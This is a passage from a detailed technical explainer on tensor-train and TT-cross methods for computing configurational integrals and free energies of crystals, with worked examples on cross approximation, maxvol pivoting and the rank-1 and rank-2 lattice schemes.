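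An older format, the canonical decomposition, writes the tensor as a sum of products of one-variable functions. It can be very compact, but finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard, and a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist. For a tensor train with given ranks, a best approximation always exists. The step-by-step construction uses only ordinary SVDs, and its error is at most √(d − 1) times that of the best train with the same ranks.

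If all the ranks equal r, each core in the middle of the train holds n × r² numbers, so the whole train holds about dnr². For the 256-atom crystals of Truong and colleagues, d is 768. With 20 points for each coordinate and rank 2, the train has 61,360 numbers, while the full tensor has 20⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁹⁹⁹. Rank 10 would take 1.5 million numbers, and rank 100 about 153 million, which would still fit in a laptop's memory.

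Building the train with SVDs requires the full tensor, so this method is useless for a crystal. In practice an algorithm called TT-cross builds the train from a small selection of the tensor's entries.

### The integral as a product of small matrices

On the grid, the configurational integral is approximately

Z ≈ Σ w(i₁) w(i₂) ⋯ w(i_d) F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d)

where the sum runs over every combination of the indices. Substituting the train for F gives

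Z ≈ Σ [w(i₁)G₁(i₁)] [w(i₂)G₂(i₂)] ⋯ [w(i_d)G_d(i_d)]

Each index now appears in only one bracket, so each sum can move inside its own bracket. This gives one small matrix for each coordinate,

Rₖ = Σ w(iₖ) Gₖ(iₖ)

with a sum over the n values of iₖ, and the integral is the product of these matrices:

Z ≈ R₁ R₂ ⋯ R_d

Integrating the sum of d variables over the unit cube replaces each xₖ in the cores with its mean, 1/2. The running total then grows by 1/2 at each step and ends at d/2, the correct value.

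Oseledets derived this formula for general weighted sums, and Truong and colleagues apply it to the Boltzmann factor. Their version has an extra small matrix between neighbouring cores, which can be absorbed into the core on its left. For 768 coordinates with 20 points each, at rank 2, forming the matrices takes about 61,000 multiplications. Multiplying them from left to right takes only about 3,000 more, because the running result is always a short vector.

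Z can be far too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent. For example, if each coordinate contributes a factor of 0.1, as it might with lengths in ångströms, Z is 10⁻⁷⁶⁸. A program can avoid this problem by rescaling the vector after each step and adding up the logarithms of the scale factors. This gives ln Z, which is the quantity needed to calculate the free energy.

The result has two sources of error. The quadrature rule can miss detail between the grid points, and the train may not reproduce the values on the grid. A finer grid reduces the first error, and doubling n at most doubles the train's storage, because the TT ranks on any grid are at most those of the underlying continuous function. The train's error depends on the ranks.

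### What sets the rank

Almost every tensor filled with random numbers has full rank, so its train would be no smaller than the tensor itself. Compression relies on structure in the function. For a Boltzmann factor, that structure is weak or simple coupling between the coordinates.

It also depends on which coordinates one uses. In the example of the two atoms, replace x and y by p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (x − y)/√2. The Boltzmann factor becomes

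exp(−(1 − c)p²/2) × exp(−(1 + c)q²/2)

which has rank 1 for any c. These new coordinates are the pair's normal modes.

The ranks also depend on the order of the coordinates. Suppose there are two separate pairs of atoms, each with c = 0.5. If partners are next to each other in the train, an error of 10⁻⁴ requires ranks of about 7, 1 and 7. The middle rank is 1 because nothing connects the two pairs. If the train instead lists one atom from each pair and then their partners, the middle link cuts both pairs and requires rank 36. In this order, the middle rank grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

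Rohrbach, Dolgov and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Bounds for Approximating Gaussian Densities in the Tensor-Train Format*, proved general limits for functions of the form exp(−½xᵀΓx). For a crystal with linear springs, Γ is the Hessian divided by kT. Cutting the train at link k divides Γ into blocks, and the off-diagonal block describes the coupling across the cut. If every such block has at most l nonzero singular values, none larger than σ, then a relative error ε requires ranks no larger than

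[(1 + 7σ/λ_min) ln(7ld/ε)]ˡ

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Γ. The temperature cancels from the ratio σ/λ_min. Heating a crystal with linear springs therefore widens the peak of the Boltzmann factor without changing the ranks it needs.

The bound depends on the number of variables d only through a logarithm, so under these conditions a tensor train escapes the curse of dimensionality. The bound is loose, however. For two atoms with c = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁴, it allows a rank of 94, when 7 is enough. In numerical tests with 5 to 40 variables, Rohrbach and colleagues found that the rank did not grow with d as the bound suggests. But with 15 variables, the ranks grew exponentially as the exponent l rose from 1 to 4.

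A second theorem covers blocks with many singular values that shrink exponentially, and its bound grows roughly as a power of d/ε. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested chains of up to 20 weakly coupled pendulums, whose motion is not exactly linear, and found that the ranks grew in proportion to the number of pendulums.

These results give a weak bound on the rank for a three-dimensional crystal in atomic coordinates. In the 256-atom copper block, with the atoms listed layer by layer, a cut halfway along the list leaves two slabs that touch along two planes, one inside the block and one across its periodic boundary. Each plane has 32 atoms on either side, so even if only nearest neighbours interact, l can be as large as 192. The bound is then above 10²⁶⁰. The true rank may be much lower, since the bound is an upper limit and many of the couplings may be weak. But there is no general guarantee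 that it is low, so one has to test it for each material.

The exponential in the Boltzmann factor causes the difficulty. The rank of a sum of two tensor trains is at most the sum of their ranks, but multiplying the trains entry by entry multiplies their ranks. The energy of a crystal with linear springs is a sum over pairs of coordinates, and such sums compress well. For 19 variables with every pair coupled, Oseledets found ranks of at most 11, while the canonical form had 171 terms. The same argument limits the rank to 386 for 768 variables. The exponential turns this sum into a product with one factor for each pair, so the ranks can multiply.

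### Earlier integrals by tensor train

Ivan Oseledets and Eugene Tyrtyshnikov proposed integration by tensor train in 2010, in the paper that introduced TT-cross. *Tensor-Train Numerical Integration of Multivariate Functions with Singularities* (Vysotsky, Smirnov and Tyrtyshnikov, 2021) describes that early work as a proof of concept on model functions. The 2021 paper applies the method to a Feynman integral from particle physics, where the tensor-train method outperformed a Monte Carlo method.

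Dolgov and Savostyanov (2019) achieved the most striking accuracy in *Parallel cross interpolation for high–precision calculation of high–dimensional integrals*, where they computed integrals from the theory of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. In their tests, the error fell roughly as the seventh power of the number of function evaluations, so ten times as many evaluations made it about ten million times smaller. With plain Monte Carlo, the same increase reduces the error by a factor of about three. Using extended-precision arithmetic, they calculated one integral in more than a thousand dimensions to over a hundred digits.

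Alexandrov and Truong, who also worked on THOR, helped develop a direct forerunner of the crystal method at Los Alamos. *Challenging the Curse of Dimensionality in Multidimensional Numerical Integration* (Vuchkov, Alexandrov and colleagues, January 2023) combined tensor trains with standard integration rules such as Simpson's and Gauss–Legendre. For smooth functions of 10 to 100 variables, the error fell with the grid spacing at the rate expected of each rule in one dimension.

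These tests were much easier than a crystal calculation. Two of the functions, a Gaussian bell and an exponential, are products of one-variable functions, so a train of rank 1 represents them exactly. Vuchkov and colleagues conclude that the method competes with Monte Carlo in up to several hundred dimensions if the function is regular enough and has an accurate low-rank train. The crystal calculations had to show whether a Boltzmann factor has such a train.

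### Integral decimation

Grimm, Staat and Eaves (2025), at the University of Colorado Boulder, developed another way to compute partition functions with tensor trains. Their method, described in *The Integral Decimation Method for Quantum Dynamics and Statistical Mechanics*, builds the train from the terms of the energy instead of from sampled values. The journal *Quantum* published the paper in April 2026.

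The method starts with the constant function 1, which has rank 1, and multiplies it by the Boltzmann factor of one interaction at a time. The factor for a pair interaction depends on only two variables, so an SVD separates it easily. Each multiplication raises the ranks, so the program discards singular values below a threshold before moving to the next interaction. It never needs the full tensor. The procedure comes from quantum circuit simulation, and each interaction corresponds to a quantum gate.

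The cores are continuous functions instead of tables of values. They are written as sums of polynomials, so one can integrate and differentiate them exactly. Grimm and colleagues also include the inverse temperature among the variables, so they can compute the internal energy from an exact derivative of the train. Truong and colleagues have to approximate this derivative with a finite difference.

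The example was a Gaussian of two variables whose coupling corresponds to c = −0.4 in the notation above, so each singular value is about one fifth of the previous one. The computed terms resembled those of Mehler's formula. Some terms take negative values and so are not probability distributions, even though the sum of all the terms is proportional to a probability distribution.

The main classical test was the chiral XY model, a chain of spins that each point in a direction within a plane. The energy includes an interaction between neighbours, which is lowest when their directions differ by a fixed angle, and the effect of an external field. For 20 spins, Grimm and colleagues computed the free energy, entropy, internal energy and specific heat as continuous functions of temperature. The results were indistinguishable from those of the transfer-matrix method, which integrates over one spin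 after another and is numerically exact for such a chain. The entropy became negative at low temperature, as it can in a classical model.

They also simulated a quantum particle on a chain of sites in contact with a noisy environment. The interactions link distant moments in time, and no simple transfer matrix exists. The results for four sites agreed with an established, numerically exact method. They had no reference result for a 40-site calculation, which used the settings that had worked for four sites.

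Both applications are one-dimensional because the variables form a line in space or time. Grimm and colleagues restrict the method to such problems because tensor-network methods for higher dimensions are less developed. They also expect the ranks to grow with stronger coupling and near critical points. A crystal such as the 256-atom copper block would be much harder, since it has 1,536 pairs of nearest neighbours and each pair involves six coordinates.

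The method also needs an energy that splits into terms with few variables, but realistic interatomic potentials often don't split this way. For example, the tight-binding formula for copper takes the square root of a sum over all the neighbours of an atom, and the neural network for argon combines information from many atoms at once. TT-cross needs only the value of U for each arrangement it selects, so it can use any of these potentials regardless of their form.

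## TT-cross: building the train from a few values

A singular value decomposition needs every entry of its matrix. With 768 coordinates and 20 points for each, the first unfolding of the Boltzmann factor has 20 rows and about 10⁹⁹⁸ columns. The inner products between those 20 rows would be enough to find the first core, but each is a sum of about 10⁹⁹⁸ terms. TT-cross avoids these sums by rebuilding each unfolding from a few of its rows and columns.

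### Rebuilding a matrix from a cross

Choose r columns and r rows of a matrix A. Let C hold the chosen columns, R the chosen rows, and P the r × r block where they intersect. The cross approximation (other names are skeleton and CUR approximation) is

A ≈ C P⁻¹ R

The formula is exact if A has rank r and P is invertible, as Tyrtyshnikov, Goreinov and Zamarashkin explain in *Pseudo-Skeleton Approximations*. The chosen columns are then linearly independent, so every other column is a linear combination of them, and its entries in the r chosen rows determine the coefficients. The matrix P⁻¹R contains these coefficients. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10, the formula uses 19,900 of the million entries.

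For example, the values of x + y on a small grid form a matrix of rank 2:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| x = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| x = 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

If we choose the first and last rows and columns, P has the rows (1, 4) and (4, 7), and its determinant is 7 − 16 = −9. To recover the entry at x = 1, y = 3, we first need the values of column y = 3 in the chosen rows, which are 3 and 6. Multiplying them by P⁻¹ gives the coefficients 1/3 and 2/3. Row x = 1 contains 2 and 5 in the chosen columns, so the formula gives 2 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 4, the correct value.

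Any two rows and any two columns would work equally well here. The choice matters when the rank is only approximately 2. Suppose the entry at x = 0, y = 2 is 2.1 instead of 2. The formula's largest error is then 0.07 if we use the outer rows and columns, but if we use the first two of each, it gives 7.5 in the far corner, where the true value is 7.

### The maximum-volume rule

The volume of a square block is the absolute value of its determinant. It is 9 for the outer block and only 1.2 for the block in the top left corner. The error at any entry outside the cross is, apart from its sign,

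E = det B / det P

where B is P enlarged by the row and column of that entry. For the far corner, this gives 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A small volume in the denominator magnifies the error, so the maximum-volume rule chooses the rows and columns whose intersection has the largest volume.

A short argument shows how good this choice is. Each entry of B⁻¹ is the determinant of an r × r block of B, divided by det B. If no r × r block of A has a larger volume than P, no entry of B⁻¹ can exceed 1/|E|. A matrix of size r + 1 with entries this small has no singular value above (r + 1)/|E|, so the smallest singular value of B is at least |E|/(r + 1). But B is part of A, so this value cannot exceed σᵣ₊₁, the next singular value of A after the first r. Therefore

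|E| ≤ (r + 1) σᵣ₊₁

Goreinov and Tyrtyshnikov proved this theorem, and Alexandrov and Petsev also rely on it. In the example, σ₃ is about 0.047, so the bound is 0.14, and the actual error was 0.07. An SVD can reduce the largest error to σᵣ₊₁ or less, so the largest error of the cross is at most r + 1 times the SVD bound.

Finding the block of maximum volume is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every matrix. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has about 7 × 10⁴⁶ blocks of size 10 × 10. Civril (2010) proved in *Exponential Inapproximability of Selecting a Maximum Volume Sub-matrix* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain exponential factor of the maximum. However, *On maximum volume submatrices and cross approximation* (2019) points out that a block with close to the maximum volume gives a good approximation of the matrix, and that a block with far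 less volume can too.

In practice, programs use a heuristic called maxvol. It takes a tall matrix M with r columns and looks for r good rows:

1. Start with any r rows that form an invertible block P.
2. Compute M P⁻¹, which expresses every row of M as a combination of the r current rows.
3. Find the largest coefficient. If its absolute value is above 1 + ε, swap that row for the current row that the coefficient multiplies.
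4. Repeat until no coefficient is above 1 + ε.

Each swap multiplies the volume by the absolute value of the coefficient, so the volume keeps rising. Because the volume has an upper limit, the procedure must stop, as *Maximal Volume Matrix Cross Approximation for Image Compression and Least Squares Solution* (2023) explains. Alexandrov and Petsev use ε = 0.02. In the example, if we use the columns y = 1 and y = 4 and start from the first two rows, the volume is 3. The last row equals −2 times the first plus 3 times the second, so maxvol replaces the second row with the last, and the volume rises to 9. All the coefficients are then between 0 and 1, so the search ends.

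No single swap of rows can improve the resulting block by more than the tolerance. To choose columns as well, the program fixes the rows and applies maxvol to the columns, then alternates between the two.

### A sweep along the train

TT-cross applies the same idea at every link of the train. A cut at link k splits each grid point into a head (its first k indices) and a tail (the rest), which label the rows and columns of the kth unfolding. The algorithm keeps r heads and r tails at each link. Joining a kept head to a kept tail gives a pivot, and the values at the r² pivots form the pivot matrix Pₖ. Fixing a head and a tail and varying the one index between them gives a fibre of n values. The train is then

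F(i₁, …, i_d) ≈ T₁(i₁) P₁⁻¹ T₂(i₂) P₂⁻¹ ⋯ T_d(i_d)

where Tₖ(iₖ) contains the values of the function for every kept head before coordinate k and every kept tail after it. The product Tₖ(iₖ)Pₖ⁻¹ is a core in the usual sense. The inverses are the extra small matrices in the formula of Truong and colleagues.

The original algorithm starts with r guessed tails at every link and moves from left to right. At coordinate k it does the following:

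1. It attaches each of the n values of iₖ to each of the r heads from the previous link, which gives rn candidate heads.
2. It evaluates the function at every candidate head joined to each of the r tails at link k, and arranges the nr² values as a matrix with rn rows and r columns.
3. It uses maxvol to choose r of the rows, which become the heads at link k.
4. It moves on to the next coordinate.

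When TT-cross reaches the end of the train, it chooses new tails in the same way, working from right to left. It keeps sweeping back and forth until the train stops changing.

The function x + y + z, with each variable running from 0 to 3, illustrates one pass. The pass starts with the tails (0, 0) and (3, 3) for y and z at the first link, and the tails 0 and 3 for z at the second. For each x, the first matrix has the row (x, x + 6), and maxvol chooses x = 0 and x = 3. Combining these with the four values of y gives eight candidate heads. Their rows are (s, s + 3), where s = x + y, and maxvol chooses the two extremes, (0, 0) and (3, 3). The resulting train is exact because the function has rank 2 at both links. For a sum of ten such variables, the train would use 144 of more than a million function values.

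TT-cross recovers any tensor exactly if the ranks are right and every pivot matrix is invertible. *Black box cross approximation for multidimensional arrays*, a summary of Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov's 2010 paper, gives the number of entries as O(dnr²) and mentions integrals in hundreds and even thousands of dimensions. For 768 coordinates with 20 points each, one pass takes about as many evaluations as the train has numbers, which is 61,000 at rank 2 and 1.5 million at rank 10. The 20,000-step MD runs of Truong and colleagues needed one calculation of the energy and forces per step, so TT-cross does not necessarily take less computation than a simulation, even at rank 2.

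The original algorithm keeps its ranks fixed. Dolgov and Savostyanov note that this limits the accuracy if a rank is too low, and that there may be no invertible pivot matrix to start from if it is too high. A later version, which Alexandrov and Petsev use, treats two neighbouring coordinates at once. It evaluates a matrix with rn rows and nr columns, then uses an SVD of this small matrix to find the rank required for the link. A sweep in both directions takes up to 2dn²r² evaluations, which for the same grid is 2.5 million at rank 2 and 61 million at rank 10. A third version searches each of these matrices for the entry with the largest error and adds it as a single new pivot, which brings the number of evaluations back to O(dnr²).

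For a whole train, the error bound is much weaker than for a matrix. Savostyanov (2013), in *Quasioptimality of maximum–volume cross interpolation of tensors*, considered trains with maximum-volume pivots at every link. If the error of the best train is small enough, the largest error of the cross is at most

(2r + κr + 1)^⌈log₂ d⌉ × (r + 1)

times the error of the best train with the same ranks. Here κ measures how close the pivot matrices are to singular, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The factor does not grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. But for 768 coordinates at rank 2, even with κ at its minimum of 1, it is 3 × 7¹⁰, or about 850 million. Moreover, maxvol does not guarantee maximum-volume pivots. The accuracy of a practical calculation therefore has to come from tests, not from this theorem.

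### The narrow peak

The Boltzmann factor of a crystal is hard for such a search. Moving each of 768 independent normal modes from the peak by one thermal width, the standard deviation of its Gaussian, multiplies the integrand by e⁻³⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. Moving each by 1.4 widths gives about 10⁻³²⁷, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. On a grid that extends four widths to either side of the peak, the value at a random point is typically around 10⁻⁸⁸⁹. A search that starts at such a point finds only zeros, so every available block has volume zero.

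Rescaling the values would prevent the rounding to zero, but the choice of pivot would still matter. If the coordinates were independent, any point with a nonzero value would work as a pivot, because all the fibres along a given coordinate would have the same shape. But atoms in a crystal push on each other. When one atom is far from its site, the most favourable positions of its neighbours shift too, so fibres through that arrangement peak in the wrong places.

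Truong and colleagues say that TT-cross may miss the peak entirely, and that the fibres it samples may not resolve the peak unless the grid lines up with the lowest-energy arrangement. If the grid spacing is one thermal width and the minimum lies halfway between grid points in every coordinate, the largest value on the grid is only e⁻⁹⁶, or about 10⁻⁴², of the true maximum. Truong and colleagues also report that standard TT-cross often produces very high ranks or large errors for the Boltzmann factor.

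*Learning tensor networks with tensor cross interpolation* (Núñez Fernández, Ritter and colleagues, 2025) lists very narrow peaks among the cases where TT-cross can get stuck in one part of the grid, as a Monte Carlo simulation can. Its example is a tensor with only two nonzero entries, far apart. If the algorithm starts from one, it never finds the other, because each update changes only a couple of neighbouring indices. The train matches every value the algorithm has checked, so the search ends with a small estimated error and a wrong result.

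To remedy this, Núñez Fernández and colleagues let the user propose pivots. The program splits each proposed point into a head and a tail at every link, adds them to the lists, and continues its normal sweeps. This fixed every such problem they had met, and they suggest that Monte Carlo could supply the points. For a crystal, the most obvious points to propose are the lattice positions, since they give the location of the peak in advance.

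The train must also be accurate where the integrand is far below its peak. At temperature T, each of the 768 coordinates has an average potential energy of kT/2, so a typical arrangement lies 384 kT above the minimum. Nearly all of the integral therefore comes from arrangements where the integrand is around 10⁻¹⁶⁷ of its maximum. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ of the maximum would satisfy most tolerances, but it would be 10¹⁵¹ times larger than the integrand in those arrangements. A train can give a good integral only if its error shrinks with the function, which the maximum-volume bound does not guarantee. Núñez Fernández and colleagues offer an option that helps with long-tailed integrands. It weights each local error by sums over all the other coordinates, and so chooses pivots by their effect on the integral.

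### Nearly dependent pivots

The formula for the train also contains the inverse of every pivot matrix. If two rows of such a matrix are almost multiples of each other, the inverse has very large entries and magnifies any error in the values. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, measures how much the inverse can magnify errors.

Weak coupling makes this instability worse. In the earlier example of two atoms on a line with the Boltzmann factor exp(−(x² + y²)/2 + cxy), the heads x = 0 and x = 1 and the tails y = 0 and y = 1 give a pivot matrix with a condition number of about 9 when c = 0.5. When c = 0.01, the function is very nearly a product, and the condition number is about 500. The second pivot then adds little information but makes the inverse much less stable. Rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ would remain negligible after this magnification. The greater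 danger is that the inverse can also magnify the part of the function that a train of the chosen rank cannot represent.

Núñez Fernández and colleagues avoid inverting the pivot matrix by using a form of Gaussian elimination. Their program picks the largest entry of the matrix as a pivot, then subtracts from the matrix the product of the pivot's column and row, divided by the pivot. This sets that row and column to zero, and the program repeats the step on the remainder. After r steps, the remainder is exactly the error of the cross approximation, so the program can stop when the remainder's largest entry falls below the tolerance. The program stores triangular matrices, which it can use to solve linear systems by simple substitution, and never constructs the pivot matrix.

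They also rebuild the list of pivots at each link instead of only adding to it. Bad pivots typically arise when the search starts where the function is small and later finds much larger values. Rebuilding lets the algorithm discard these early pivots, whereas an algorithm that never removes a pivot has to start close to the maximum. Rebuilding takes slightly more function evaluations.

Alexandrov and Petsev use another safeguard in their 2026 alloy method. They replace the columns of each fibre matrix with orthogonal ones that span the same space, then apply maxvol to those. The resulting cores are mathematically the same as before, but none of their entries exceeds 1.02. These techniques stabilise the arithmetic but do not reduce the rank the function needs. When Alexandrov and Petsev tried TT-cross directly on the Boltzmann factor of a nickel–aluminium crystal, they measured condition numbers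 of up to 1.5 × 10⁶. For crystals of identical atoms, Truong and colleagues had avoided searching for pivots by using the crystal's symmetry to fix them in advance.

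## The rank-1 and rank-2 schemes for crystals

In a perfect crystal, the lattice gives the location of the Boltzmann factor's peak before any calculation starts. The direct TT-cross method of Truong and colleagues puts its first pivot at this peak, so it has nothing to search for. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose an interatomic potential, a volume V and a temperature T.
2. Place the atoms on their lattice sites. Truong and colleagues use the Atomic Simulation Environment, a Python library, for this.
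3. For each of the 3N coordinates, set up a grid of n points centred on the atom's site.
4. Compute the energy along the chosen fibres with LAMMPS and convert each energy to a Boltzmann factor.
5. Integrate the fibres numerically and combine the results into ln Z.
6. Repeat at a slightly different temperature and a slightly different volume, and take differences to get the internal energy E and the pressure P.

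The rank determines which fibres step 4 needs and how step 5 combines them.

### One pivot at the energy minimum

At rank 1, each pivot matrix is a single number, and its volume is that number's absolute value. The maximum-volume rule therefore selects the largest entry of the tensor, which is the peak value f = exp(−βU₀), where U₀ is the energy with every atom on its site. The fibre fₖ contains the n values of the Boltzmann factor as coordinate k runs over its grid and the other coordinates stay fixed at their sites.

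Let j be the central index of each grid. The cross approximation of the first unfolding is then

F(i₁, i₂, …, i₃ₙ) ≈ f₁(i₁) × F(j, i₂, …, i₃ₙ) / f

where the last subscript stands for 3N. The second factor has one free coordinate fewer, and the same step separates i₂ from the rest. After 3N − 1 steps, only fibres are left:

F(i₁, i₂, …, i₃ₙ) ≈ f × [f₁(i₁)/f] × [f₂(i₂)/f] × ⋯

The approximation is exact when at most one coordinate is displaced from its site. For any other arrangement, it sums the energy that each displacement would add on its own, which leaves out the tendency of neighbouring atoms to move together.

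Each coordinate now has its own factor, so the integral is

Z ≈ f × ∏ (w·fₖ)/f

where w·fₖ is the sum of the fibre's values multiplied by the quadrature weights w.

### From 768 fibres to one

For the 256-atom blocks of copper and argon, this formula needs 768 fibres. Symmetry makes most of them redundant. Every atom in these crystals has the same surroundings, so the three fibres of one atom serve for all:

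Z ≈ f × [(w·f₁/f)(w·f₂/f)(w·f₃/f)]ᴺ

In a cubic crystal the x, y and z directions are equivalent too, and a single fibre is enough:

Z ≈ f × (w·f₁/f)³ᴺ

Truong and colleagues give this last formula for the face-centred cubic, body-centred cubic and diamond structures. The β form of tin is tetragonal, with one axis different from the other two, so it needs two fibres.

A cubic crystal therefore needs only n energy evaluations at each volume. For each one, LAMMPS computes the energy of the block with one atom at a different point along one axis and the other 255 atoms on their sites. In copper, equal steps to the left and right give the same energy, which halves the number of distinct evaluations.

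In the paper, the symmetry comes from the user's choice of lattice and is built into the formulas from the start. The Los Alamos National Laboratory press release instead describes a custom variant of TT-cross that "identifies the important crystal symmetries".

The number of atoms appears in the last formula only as an exponent and through U₀. A larger block therefore gives the same free energy per atom, as long as the smaller block is large enough that the displaced atom doesn't interact with its own periodic copies.

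Copper's energy is about −3.5 eV per atom, so at 300 K the peak value f for 256 atoms is around 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, far too large for double precision. A program therefore has to measure energies from U₀ and work with logarithms:

ln Z ≈ −βU₀ + 3N ln I, with I = Σ w(i) exp(−β[U(i) − U₀])

Every exponential in I is between 0 and 1, and I is a length, roughly the distance one atom can move along one axis.

### A worked coordinate

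If a coordinate's energy rises as ½κu², where u is the displacement and the stiffness κ is 5 eV/Å², then its thermal width at 300 K (kT = 0.02585 eV) is √(kT/κ) = 0.072 Å. A grid of nine points spaced one thermal width apart gives the following values.

| Displacement (Å) | Energy above U₀ (eV) | Boltzmann factor relative to the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ±0.072 | 0.013 | 0.6065 |
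| ±0.144 | 0.052 | 0.1353 |
| ±0.216 | 0.116 | 0.0111 |
| ±0.288 | 0.207 | 0.0003 |

The nine factors add up to 2.5066. Weighting every point by the grid spacing gives the integral I = 2.5066 × 0.0719 = 0.180 Å. This agrees with the exact integral, √(2πkT/κ), to five digits.

For 768 such coordinates, 3N ln I is −1,316. This number depends on the unit of length, but the free energy does not, because it depends on the ratio of I to the thermal de Broglie wavelength Λ. For copper at 300 K, Λ is 0.126 Å, and the vibrations contribute −3kT ln(I/Λ), or −27.5 meV per atom. An Einstein crystal with springs of stiffness κ has exactly this free energy. Because I is raised to the power 768, an I that is 1% too large raises ln Z by 7.6 and lowers the free energy by 0.8 meV per atom.

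### Energy and pressure from differences

The energy and pressure come from one-sided differences of ln Z:

E ≈ 3N/(2β) − [ln Z(β + Δβ) − ln Z(β)]/Δβ

P ≈ [ln Z(V + ΔV) − ln Z(V)]/(βΔV)

The potential energies along a fibre do not depend on temperature. If the grid stays the same, the program can reuse them with a new β, so the temperature step needs no further LAMMPS calculations. One set of n energies then gives ln Z at every temperature for that volume. The volume step needs a second set, with the atoms on a slightly larger lattice.

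A one-sided difference has an error proportional to its step. For the coordinate above, a 1% step in β makes the energy 0.19 meV per atom too low. The pressure formula gives the average pressure between V and V + ΔV. Copper has a bulk modulus of about 140 GPa, so a 1% step makes the pressure 0.7 GPa too low, and a 0.01% step makes it 7 MPa too low. Alexandrov and Petsev (2026) take steps of 1% in both directions from V, which cancels the leading part of this error.

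Rounding errors limit how small the step can be. Suppose the potential returns energies in single precision, with about seven significant digits. The total energy of the copper block, around −900 eV, then has a rounding error of up to 0.00003 eV. Two such errors, divided by a 0.01% change in volume, can shift the pressure by 30 MPa, several times the 7 MPa error from the step itself. Truong and colleagues call their choice of both steps empirical.

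In the volume step, the lattice sites move apart but the grid of displacements around each site stays the same. A molecular dynamics program instead stretches both the lattice and the displacements, then adds a kinetic term. Alexandrov and Petsev prove that the two definitions give the same pressure, so any disagreement between the tensor-train and LAMMPS pressures comes from numerical or approximation error.

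### A second pivot on the superdiagonal

Rank 1 was enough for copper and tin, but Truong and colleagues needed rank 2 for argon. Their second pivot uses a motion that a single pivot represents very badly. If every coordinate moves by one thermal width in the same direction, the whole crystal shifts rigidly and its energy does not change. The rank-1 train instead adds up 768 separate energy increases and gives this arrangement a Boltzmann factor about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ times the peak value.

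If all the grids have the same spacing, these rigid shifts are the grid points whose indices are all equal. They form the superdiagonal of the tensor, the counterpart of a matrix's main diagonal, and the Boltzmann factor has its peak value f at every point on it. (A shift along the x axis alone also costs no energy, but it is not on the superdiagonal, because the y and z indices stay at the centre.)

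The second pivot is the point on the superdiagonal where every coordinate has moved by a distance δ, which has to be a whole number of grid steps. Cutting the train after coordinate k splits both pivots into heads and tails. Combining them gives the pivot matrix Sᵏ:

| | Later coordinates at their sites | Later coordinates shifted by δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First k coordinates at their sites | f | mixed value |
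| First k coordinates shifted by δ | mixed value | f |

The mixed values are smaller than f because they belong to arrangements in which only part of the crystal has shifted. At each link, the train uses the inverse of Sᵏ, which Truong and colleagues call Mᵏ.

Each core in the middle of the train contains four fibres. In all of them coordinate k runs over its grid, and the other coordinates are fixed as follows:

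| Core entry | Coordinates before k | Coordinates after k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1,:,1) | at their sites | at their sites |
| (2,:,1) | shifted by δ | at their sites |
| (1,:,2) | at their sites | shifted by δ |
| (2,:,2) | shifted by δ | shifted by δ |

The preprint labels two of these entries (2,:,1) and prints the same formula for both. The last entry should be (2,:,2), with shifted coordinates after k as well as before it.

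The first and last cores have two fibres each, so 256 atoms require 3,068 fibres in total unless symmetry reduces the number. Higher ranks work the same way, with r pivots on the superdiagonal and r × r matrices.

These pivots are nested, meaning that dropping the last coordinate of a head leaves a head of the previous link, and dropping the first coordinate of a tail leaves a tail of the next. Dolgov and Savostyanov cite a theorem guaranteeing that, with nested pivots, the train reproduces every sampled fibre exactly. The theorem does not guarantee any level of accuracy elsewhere.

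### Two atoms, two pivots

The smallest example is a pair of atoms on a line, joined by a spring and free to move together. Their energy is ½κ(u₁ − u₂)², again with κ = 5 eV/Å² and a temperature of 300 K, so the thermal width of each fibre is 0.072 Å as before. Let the peak value f be 1, and put the second pivot one thermal width from the first. If only one atom moves by δ, the Boltzmann factor is exp(−½) = 0.607, so

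S = [1, 0.607; 0.607, 1] and S⁻¹ = [1.582, −0.960; −0.960, 1.582]

with a semicolon between the rows. The determinant of S is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632.

Moving both atoms by half a width, to the point midway between the pivots, tests the approximation. This is a rigid shift, so the true value is 1. Both fibres of each atom have the value 0.882 there. Multiplying S⁻¹ by the row (0.882, 0.882) on the left and by the same numbers as a column on the right gives the rank-2 value, 0.970. Rank 1 gives 0.779, the square of the fibre value.

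For the integral, suppose that the grid is wide enough to contain both peaks. Each fibre then integrates to I = 0.180 Å, and the product of the small matrices is

Z ≈ 2I²/(1 + s)

where s is the mixed value, 0.607 in this case. Rank 1 gives I².

Z itself has no fixed exact value here, because it grows with the width of the grid as the pair gets more room to drift. But the mean potential energy of the pair does settle as the grid gets wider. The pair has one spring, so this energy is kT/2. The rank-1 train treats the two atoms as two separate oscillators and gives kT. Differentiating the rank-2 formula with δ held fixed gives

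⟨U⟩ = kT × [1 − x/(eˣ + 1)], with x = δ²/(2 × width²)

The result depends strongly on δ:

| δ in thermal widths | Mixed value s | Determinant of S | Mean potential energy (exact: 0.5 kT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.998 kT |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.221 | 0.941 kT |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.811 kT |
| 1.6 | 0.278 | 0.923 | 0.722 kT |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.982 | 0.762 kT |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 | 0.951 kT |
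| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.0000 | 0.997 kT |

### The determinant argument

Truong and colleagues justify their pivots with the maximum-volume rule. The determinant of a 2 × 2 block cannot exceed f², because it is the difference of two products of entries, and all the entries are between 0 and f. If the Boltzmann factor is very steep, the mixed values are close to zero, and the determinant of S is close to f². The pivots are then nearly optimal by this rule, and Truong and colleagues say that this holds "in many cases".

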